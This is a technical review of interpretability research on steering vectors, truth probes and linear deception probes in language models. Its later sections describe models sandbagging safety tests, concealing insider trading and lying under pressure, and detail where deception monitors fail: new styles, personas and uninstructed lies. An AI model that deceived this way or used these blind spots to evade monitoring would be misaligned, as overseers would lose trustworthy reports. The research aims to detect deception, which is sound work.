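Multiple-choice questions give researchers a clear right answer to measure, but people mostly use chatbots to write text. Tan's team chose multiple-choice questions partly because earlier work had found that results in the two formats usually agree. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) partly supports this. When GPT-4 rated free-form answers, the average-difference vector had the largest effect on most datasets, as it had on multiple-choice questions, and came second to a classifier's direction on the rest. This shows that the ranking of methods carries over to free-form text, but not that each vector works there.

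*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested CAA on newer models, including Llama 3.1, and then had them generate open-ended answers. The scores below are averages for how strongly the answers showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

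Sycophancy rose and fell with the vector, as it had in 2023. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it also reduced them slightly. The hallucination vector increased hallucination whether the researchers added or subtracted it, although in Llama 2 7B the 2023 vector had increased hallucination when added and reduced it when subtracted. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the comparison is rough. Of the three behaviors, only sycophancy clearly supported the original claim about free text.

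The odd hallucination result may come partly from damaged text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces degenerate output, which a language model judge can mistake for the target behaviour, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination. It therefore has the judge score text quality separately, following AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, 12 of 288 sets of matched answers included at least one that did not finish within 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added. The researchers removed these sets before scoring, but milder damage could have remained.

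Steering's side effects can grow on new inputs while the intended effect holds steady. A multiple-choice test can't detect this, because the model only has to produce one letter. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 13 steering methods on ordinary prompts and on prompts in other languages. Most methods conveyed the target concept about as strongly in the new languages, but 11 of the 13 hurt instruction following more there, and 9 hurt fluency more. One of the 13 was plain prompting, which simply asks for the concept in the instruction. It had the same problem with instruction following, though its effect tended to carry over to other languages better than that of methods that change activations.

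Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for writing preferences from examples of each style and tested them on summaries and emails written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Some vectors worked less well on these tasks than on the kind of text they came from. The effect varied greatly between preferences, as with the personality traits, and combining several vectors weakened the effect on every preference.

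In newer and larger models, whether steering works still depends on the behaviour being steered. This was true of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b on multiple-choice questions, and of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 in free text. The free-text averages don't show how many individual answers moved the wrong way, which was the most worrying part of Tan's findings. Steering methods other than CAA also give inconsistent results. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The original papers had each tested only a handful of models. Many of the added models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

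### Attempts at a repair

CAA adds the same vector to every activation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context. A prompt the model was about to refuse anyway gets the same push as a harmless one, so the same λ can produce different amounts of refusal. The paper's alternative accounts for how far the activation already lies along the refusal direction. This could even out the strength of steering, but it still relies on a single direction, and Braun's results suggest that for some behaviours no single direction fits most inputs.

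*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) varies the strength of steering. About a quarter of its prompts did not respond to steering vectors at standard strengths. Raising the strength λ to 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic. Measuring only the logit difference would have made this steering look successful.

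The same paper compares how well vectors from different datasets move answers in the intended direction. For four of five target datasets, the best vector came from a dataset about something else. A vector from a corrigibility dataset worked best on answers about short-sightedness, although it was nearly at right angles to the short-sightedness vector (cosine similarity −0.09). The best vector for a self-awareness dataset pointed partly in the opposite direction to that dataset's own vector (cosine similarity −0.42). If a vector for one trait can steer another trait better than that trait's own vector, its name is a poor description of what it does, even on questions where it works.

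## Truth probes that failed on negated statements and new subjects

Failures are easier to identify in truth probes than in steering vectors. A truth probe only reads a model's activations, and each test statement has a known answer, whereas a steering vector changes what the model computes, and its effects on free text can be hard to grade. Researchers want truth probes because language models sometimes write falsehoods even when they seem to have the right information. Two probes from 2022 and 2023 appeared to find that information, and much of the later work tests how well they generalize beyond the sentences they were trained on.

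### One probe with labels and one without

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They recorded a language model's activations at the end of each statement and trained a small neural network on them to predict whether the statement was true. The network has layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a number between 0 and 1. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell tested the method on OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7b, at five layers ranging from the 16th to the last.

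They trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Haller and colleagues reused this network for some of their tests, but mixed the subjects in both the training and test data.

Training this way requires someone who knows the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method for questions that people can't answer reliably. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

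CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). The two texts differ in their last word and in which of them is true. To hide the difference in wording, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability *p* of being true, and training minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

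*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The squared bracket, called the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the other term, the confidence loss, shrinks as the smaller probability approaches zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

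The loss doesn't determine whether a high *p* means true or false, so Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy both ways and kept the better result. This makes the lowest possible score 50%.

They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS also transferred between datasets. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the others, slightly more than probes trained on those datasets themselves. They suggested that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task. But accuracy was only about 62% on GPT-J, the one model in the study that, like today's chatbots, only predicts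 the next token.

### Adding the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both probes on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe did well on unseen subjects, with accuracies from 69% to 97%, though the highest came from a set about capitals, which overlaps with the cities set. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

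| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on negated companies | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, after training on negated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would be right about half the time. Five of the six probes trained only on plain statements did worse than that. They weren't simply ignoring "not". A probe that gave every negated sentence the same score as its plain version would have been wrong wherever it had been right before, so its accuracy on negated facts would have been about 18%, not the observed 37% to 41%.

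The columns with extra training are stronger evidence against the claim that the probe had found truth. Those probes were trained on the labeled plain version of every test statement, as well as negated statements on the other subject, but still got no more than 63% right.

The CCS probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on pairs of plain and negated sentences did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57% even though their loss was close to zero. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. A perfect negation detector has a loss of exactly zero because it gives *p*(*x*⁺) = 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) = 0 for every pair. In the eighth layer from the end, the probe had learned something else that lowered the loss, and its accuracy was 50.2%.

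Subtracting the averages was supposed to rule this out. It does hide the difference in averages from a linear probe, but the figures above come from a network with a hidden layer, which can also use differences in how the activations spread out. Levinstein and Herrmann's sentence pairs also differed from the longer ones Burns's team used. They say they tried various other set-ups with similar results, and that a better way of hiding the wording probably exists. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a limit to that approach, which is that removing the largest difference within the pairs leaves the next largest, and that may not be the one between true and false.

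### Why consistency does not single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that more data would not settle the matter, for reasons that differ between the two kinds of probe.

A probe trained on labeled statements learns to predict the labels, and people can confidently label only clear, uncontroversial statements. For such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being widely believed. Azaria and Mitchell's facts include the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is a common belief but not clearly true. If its label is "true", a probe for common belief predicts the label better than a probe for truth does. Researchers can remove some of these overlaps, but removing all of them would require statements that they can't label with confidence.

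CCS has no such restriction, but its loss leaves many candidates open. Suppose a probe detects what most people believe, and gives 0.95 to the sentence about five senses and 0.05 to its negation. The consistency loss is zero and the confidence loss is 0.0025, so the probe does almost perfectly on a sentence it may have got wrong. The general point is that for any statement *x* and any property *P*,

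Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1

so a probe can give coherent probabilities to a mixture of truth and *P*. Requiring the probe to obey the other laws of probability would eliminate some mixtures but would not leave truth alone.

The argument proves less than it may seem to, because a probe has to apply the same rule to both sentences of a pair. The rule "true and commonly believed", for example, gives a low score to a little-known fact and also to its negation, so the two scores don't add up to 1 and the loss rises. The rule "commonly believed" can keep the loss low, at least on questions where most people have a view. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which of the features that keep the loss low is most prominent in a particular model, and only experiments can show that.

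Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments partly answer this objection.

### Training on plain and negated statements together

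Marks and Tegmark begin their reply to the negation failure with features that correlate with truth. Let *f*⁺ be a feature that correlates with truth in both plain and negated sentences, and *f*⁻ one that correlates with truth in plain sentences but with falsehood in negated ones. Familiar pairings of names and the likelihood of the text are both examples of *f*⁻.

A probe trained on plain sentences will use both features, because both help. Training on plain and negated sentences together makes *f*⁻ useless, so the probe has to rely on *f*⁺. According to *Truth is Universal*, a linear probe trained this way on one subject transferred, though imperfectly, to other subjects and to new types of statement.

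Plots of the activations suggested that the problem shrinks in larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B, the line from false to true pointed in opposite directions for "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*". In LLaMA-2-70B, the two lines pointed the same way. A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13B model for the city statements. The lines for plain and negated sentences were opposite in early layers, then roughly at right angles, and finally aligned.

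*Probing the Geometry of Truth* extends this idea by hypothesizing that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. It tests this on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Model size alone can't be the explanation, because the model in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests was more than twice as large as LLaMA-2-13B, though older.

### An example with two directions

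In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the negation failure with a model simple enough to work through by hand. They approximate the activation *a* for a statement as

*a* ≈ μ + *t* **g** + *t s* **q**

where μ is the average for the dataset, *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector **g** is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in every sentence. The vector **q** is the polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in plain sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

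Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with **g** = (1, 0) and **q** = (0, 2), and μ has been subtracted. The simplest probe for plain sentences is the average true activation minus the average false activation, which points along **g** + **q** = (1, 2). The probe's score for a point is the point's dot product with this direction.

| Statement | True? | Point | Score along (1, 2) | Score along **g** |
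|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |

The probe classifies every plain sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly, while **g** is right in all four cases. The probe's accuracy on negated sentences depends on the relative lengths of **g** and **q**. Along the probe's direction, a true negated statement scores (**g** + **q**) · (**g** − **q**) = |**g**|² − |**q**|², here 1 − 4 = −3. If **q** is longer, the probe labels negated sentences backwards. If the lengths are equal, all negated sentences score zero and the probe does no better than chance. If **g** is longer, the probe works on negated sentences but separates true from false by a smaller margin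 than on plain ones.

The formula can account for the range of results in real models. Marks and Tegmark's lines for city statements and their negations went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned across layers, as they would if **g** grew relative to **q**. The probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on city statements fits the same pattern. Its AUROC on negated statements was about 0 in early layers and then recovered. The formula holds exactly only for a probe based on average differences, and real activations contain much more than two directions.

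Bürger's team estimated the two vectors, **g** and **q**, in LLaMA3-8B from plain and negated statements on five subjects and tested them on a sixth. The AUROC for separating true from false statements along **g** was close to 1 for both kinds of statement. Along **q**, it was close to 1 for plain statements but close to 0 for negated ones. The team found the same structure in five other models, including Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

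They then looked for further directions by adding sentences joined with "and" or "or" and sentences translated into German. Two directions still explained most of the truth-related variation, with no clear third. The general direction also worked on these new types of statement without training on them. To turn it into a classifier, the team added a direction that detects negation, because plain and negated sentences need slightly different thresholds. The classifier was trained only on simple statements, but it also correctly classified 94% of lies and honest replies in short role-play scenes. Later research on deception probes has extended this harder kind of test.

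In one control, the team removed both directions from the activations and could still train a probe that separated true from false city statements, but it failed on other subjects. Some features therefore correlate with truth only for cities. The team reduced the influence of such features by giving every subject equal weight in training, which requires data on several subjects. The team also says that the truth-related space has at least two dimensions, so other statement types could reveal more. One of Poulis's probes failed on lists of five cities, which may be such a case.

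### From simple statements to question answering

Single sentences from a template are a narrow test, and researchers have also trained probes on question-answering data, often TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human misconceptions. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes for Llama 2 7B chat on TruthfulQA and tested them on eight other datasets of short questions, summaries and sentence completions. They then trained new probes on 41 datasets, none of which shared a task type with the eight test datasets, and tested them on the same eight.

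| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on eight others | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Average-difference probe | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |

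On TruthfulQA, the logistic regression probe scored 19 points higher than asking the model. On the other datasets it scored 9 points lower, and the average-difference probe was almost at chance. Fine-tuning also generalized poorly, so the problem comes at least partly from using TruthfulQA as training data, not only from linear probes.

Training on diverse data recovered much of the loss. Accuracy generally rose as the team added more tasks, but ten examples from each dataset gave about the same accuracy as 800. In Mistral-7B, the average-difference probe reached 77.1%, almost 13 points above the better baseline, but in Llama 2 13B chat its advantage was only 1.2 points.

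Liu and colleagues take these results as a positive sign that there is a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a single boundary between correct and incorrect answers. An average accuracy of 70% is modest evidence for that. The average-difference probe's accuracy varied from 58.5% on one set of general-knowledge questions to 82.6% on science questions, and the threshold may have caused some of the errors. The probes used a fixed cut-off at zero, so a probe whose direction ranks answers well can still misclassify many of them if a new dataset shifts all the scores up or down. Such shifts don't affect AUROC, which makes it a better measure of whether the direction itself transfers.

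### Directions that differ from task to task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, measured AUROC and still found that probes often failed to transfer between datasets. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets, used another model to mark the answers, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether an answer was correct. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but mostly did not transfer to or from the biology questions and two sets of maths problems.

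Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. Calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates the difference, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The correlation between similarity and transfer was moderate, at 0.59.

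Training on several tasks did not fix the failure. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained directly on it. A probe built as a weighted sum of the other six directions, with the weights fitted to the seventh task's own data, also did worse than the directly trained probe. The seventh task's direction therefore lay at least partly outside the span of the other six.

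These findings conflict with Liu's less than the two titles suggest. Liu's team trained on 41 datasets and Azizian's on six, and even Liu's probes scored about 9 points below probes that had also trained on the test dataset. The wrong answers differed too, since Liu's were mostly random alternatives or convincing fakes written by another model, while Azizian's were the model's own mistakes. When a model gets a sum wrong, it may represent the wrong answer as right. A probe can then detect the error only from signs of difficulty or uncertainty, which could easily differ between arithmetic and biology.

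Azizian's team also reviewed earlier research on transfer. They describe the results of two studies as promising (including Azaria and Mitchell's), four as mixed, and five as generally negative (including Marks and Tegmark's, and Levinstein and Herrmann's).

### General and specific directions in the same model

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work for all kinds of statements to some that work for only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a blend of these directions, so its failure on other kinds doesn't show that no general direction exists.

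The tests were mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and covered five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behaviour. Two more datasets contained unusual lies. In one, the model changes its answer to a science or maths question to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the other, the prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one.

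Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on the five ordinary types transferred well to each other's data but scored about 0.55 on the two sets of unusual lies. Transfer in the other direction was worse for the probe trained on the "dishonest person" data, which scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

The reversal is partly due to how the team defined a lie, which led the probe to learn to classify true statements as dishonest. If the model represented only literal truth under this prompt, the probe would learn that direction with the sign flipped and score near 0 on ordinary statements. If the model represented only whether a statement meets the user's expectations, the probe might score near 1, because ordinary users expect true statements. A score of 0.28 suggests that the model represented a mixture of the two, with more weight on literal truth.

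A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. In a follow-up, the team found several mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across domains. After removing these, they found others that classified one domain accurately but performed close to chance on the rest. This is good evidence that both general and domain-specific directions exist. It doesn't show that a general direction would catch a new kind of lie, because every domain in the test was also in the training data. The researchers warn that new kinds of deception could evade even a broadly trained detector.

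Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer very poorly in Azizian's study because it ignores how much activations vary along each direction. Differences between probes along directions where activations barely vary have little effect on their scores. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8. But if the activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the probes rank inputs almost identically, and weighting by the variances raises the similarity to 0.998.

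This weighted measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is partly expected because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe that agrees with it will usually be right too. The measure therefore explains failures well, but it can't predict them in a domain without labels, which are needed to train that probe.

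The general direction also worked poorly for steering the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions by an average of 0.05 in log probability, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that a direction can be useful for monitoring many domains even if the model doesn't rely on it for its answers.

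Training a model to be a chatbot seems to make some of these directions less similar. Probes trained on the ordinary types except ethics detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, before that training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe can therefore lose accuracy when a developer updates the model, even if the test statements stay the same.

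### When the surrounding text changes

The context before a statement can also change the probe's score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) measures the probability that probes, including CCS, assign to a hypothesis before and after a change to its premise, and concludes that truth directions are sensitive to context. Some sensitivity is desirable, since "The streets are wet" should become more probable after "It has rained all night". The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2026 are different, because the facts in question did not change during the conversation.

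Role-play can also make truth probes fail. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues (2026) had three language models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. When the prompts differ, a probe can score well by recognizing the persona instead of the falsehood. The team calls for training data that separates truth from the concepts that usually accompany it, as adding "not" to statements separated truth from familiar pairs of names.

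## Deception probes tested on other kinds of lying

Deception probes are supposed to detect a model's intention to mislead. Truth probes are supposed to flag false statements, but a false statement can be an honest mistake, and a model can mislead people without stating anything false. The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a linear probe on one-line facts, and it also worked on much more elaborate deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. Other groups have since tried the same method on different models, instructions and kinds of lying.

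### The paired instructions

The probe's training data contains each fact twice, once with a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and once with a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the fact as the model's reply, so the two copies differ only in the instruction. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give the example "The blue whale is the", which could still continue with "largest" or "smallest". A logistic regression is trained to tell from the activations on the remaining tokens which instruction the model received.

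The probe's label therefore depends on the instruction, not on whether the reply is true. The difference between the two copies is meant to reflect the model's intention to finish the sentence honestly or deceptively, but it could also reflect anything else the instruction changes.

On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the team reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on several other deception datasets, including insider trading, role-play with an incentive to lie, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety test. These tests were out-of-distribution and much harder than moving from statements about cities to statements about animals. But according to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe also responded to spurious features and sometimes flagged completely honest replies. In later tests, probes of this kind often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

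### A smaller model and a different starting point

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) applied the same method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about a ninth as many parameters as the original model. Several of the new probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. The best AUROC was 0.992 on a set of 27 scenarios called AI Liar, but only 0.706 on 371 role-play scenarios, where the original probe on the larger model reached 0.964.

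The two test sets differ in what makes a reply deceptive. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions of a scenario have the same reply, and only the system prompt makes it deceptive, as in the training data. In the role-play set, the prompt is the same and the replies differ. This explains why the smaller model's probe did better on AI Liar, but not why the original probe did so well on role-play.

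Bajwa and Poesio suggest model size as a plausible cause but didn't test it. The size effect they cite is much smaller than the gap it would have to explain. An earlier probe for high-stakes conversations scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one, a difference of 0.029, while the gap on role-play was 0.258. Bajwa and Poesio's replication also used a compressed version of the model and a different rule for choosing the layer.

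Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the role-play data instead, using the same 8B model. It scored 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm insider trading, 0.706 on the model's written reports about the trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect the deception.

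To find out what the role-play probe had missed, they split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. They then searched for a few components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. With between 7 and 15 components, the score rose to about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the target datasets, so it can't be used to catch an unfamiliar kind of lie. But the results show that the role-play data contained a direction that would have transferred, and that ordinary training gave more weight to other directions.

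They also had a language model read examples for each component and guess which would generalise, without seeing the target data. A probe using the 19 components it chose scored 0.881 on the reports but 0.662 on sandbagging.

### How much depends on the instruction

The default instruction pair is only one way to ask for honesty or deception. Natarajan's team trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the options compared, which included only three layers, and the team scored the probes on a small validation set from three of its ten deception datasets.

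The team had a language model write instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, along with many rewordings of the general instruction. The team then tested a probe for each pair on all ten datasets. The table compares the default pair with the best of the 16 on each dataset. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give when nothing is at stake.

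| Dataset | Default pair | Best pair for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (the prompt tells the model to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe was close to perfect when the prompt openly told the model to lie but no better than guessing on sandbagging. Using the best single pair for all datasets raised the average by only 0.032, from 0.689 to 0.721, compared with 0.108 for choosing a different pair for each dataset. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so here too the information was available.

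Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe that matches it. The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the team picked each winner from 16 probes using the test results, so part of the gain is luck. Two further checks suggest that the matching is real but imprecise. The probe that came first on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only 8.

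One MASK example suggests why the default probe could score below 0.5. The system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. The team suspects that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

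### Pirates, poets and robots

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using 1,000 factual questions that the models answered once when told to answer honestly and once when told to answer falsely. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out questions. Kumar then added an instruction to write in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a poet or a robot, which shouldn't affect whether an answer is a lie. The average AUROC across the styles fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B.

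Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and Kumar argues that this removes the surface cues the probe had learned. To test whether broader training would help, he added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The table shows the results for the 27B model on the unseen styles.

| Style | Trained on plain answers, layer 27 | Trained on plain answers, layer 34 | Trained on plain answers and four styles, layer 34 |
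|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The style-varied probe worked well, but the varied training helped less than a comparison of the first and last columns suggests. Kumar chose the layer again for the second experiment, and at layer 34 the probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921. Most of the recovery from 0.485 therefore came with the change of layer, and the varied training added 0.062. This weakens his claim that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data. Scores on plain answers also make it hard to choose the right layer, because many layers do almost equally well on them.

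Between 29% and 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples contained no lie, because the model had given the right answer despite the instruction to deceive. The 27B probe separated these from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for the successful lies. It was detecting the deceptive instruction, or the state the instruction puts the model in, whether or not the answer was false. The probe could still be useful for spotting a model working under bad instructions, but these results give little evidence about whether it detects lies that nobody asked for. When Kumar tested the same probe on other kinds of deception, it scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on MASK. Retraining at the best layer for the target dataset gave no improvement on average.

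*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on lies that followed an added instruction, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies the models told without one. Averaging over both kinds hid the detector's failure on the uninstructed lies, which a monitor would most need to catch.

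### Falsehoods told in character

The persona tests by von Klinski and colleagues included two of the probes that Goldowsky-Dill's team had trained on paired instructions and on role-play. System prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" set the personas, and the true answers came from the same models under an ordinary assistant prompt. In a second version, von Klinski's team placed both answers after the persona prompt, so that only the answers differed.

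It also tested whether probes confuse truth with obeying instructions. In one example, the model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts for true and false answers | Same persona prompt for both | Formatting test |
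|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Plain and negated facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Plain and negated facts, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

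The probe with paired instructions fell from 0.862 to below chance once both answers had the same prompt. Two of the others barely changed, and neither had been trained on prompts that hinted at the label. In the formatting test, every probe in the table except the last gave reversed results, so these probes tended to treat a correct answer that broke the formatting instructions as the false one.

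The last row shows the team's own fix. They added yes/no questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, and trained the probe on both the right and the wrong reply. The true answer in these examples disobeys the instruction, so the probe can no longer rely on obedience to identify truth. The perfect formatting score is expected because the training data targeted that confusion. The 0.976 on personas is better evidence because the training data contained no personas. The probe also scored at least 0.900 on both persona tests in two Gemma models.

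The "Did you lie?" probe probably still confuses lying with other things. On Gemma 4 31B, it was nearly perfect on the formatting test and on two tests of whether it confused lying with likely text or with a persona's private beliefs, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

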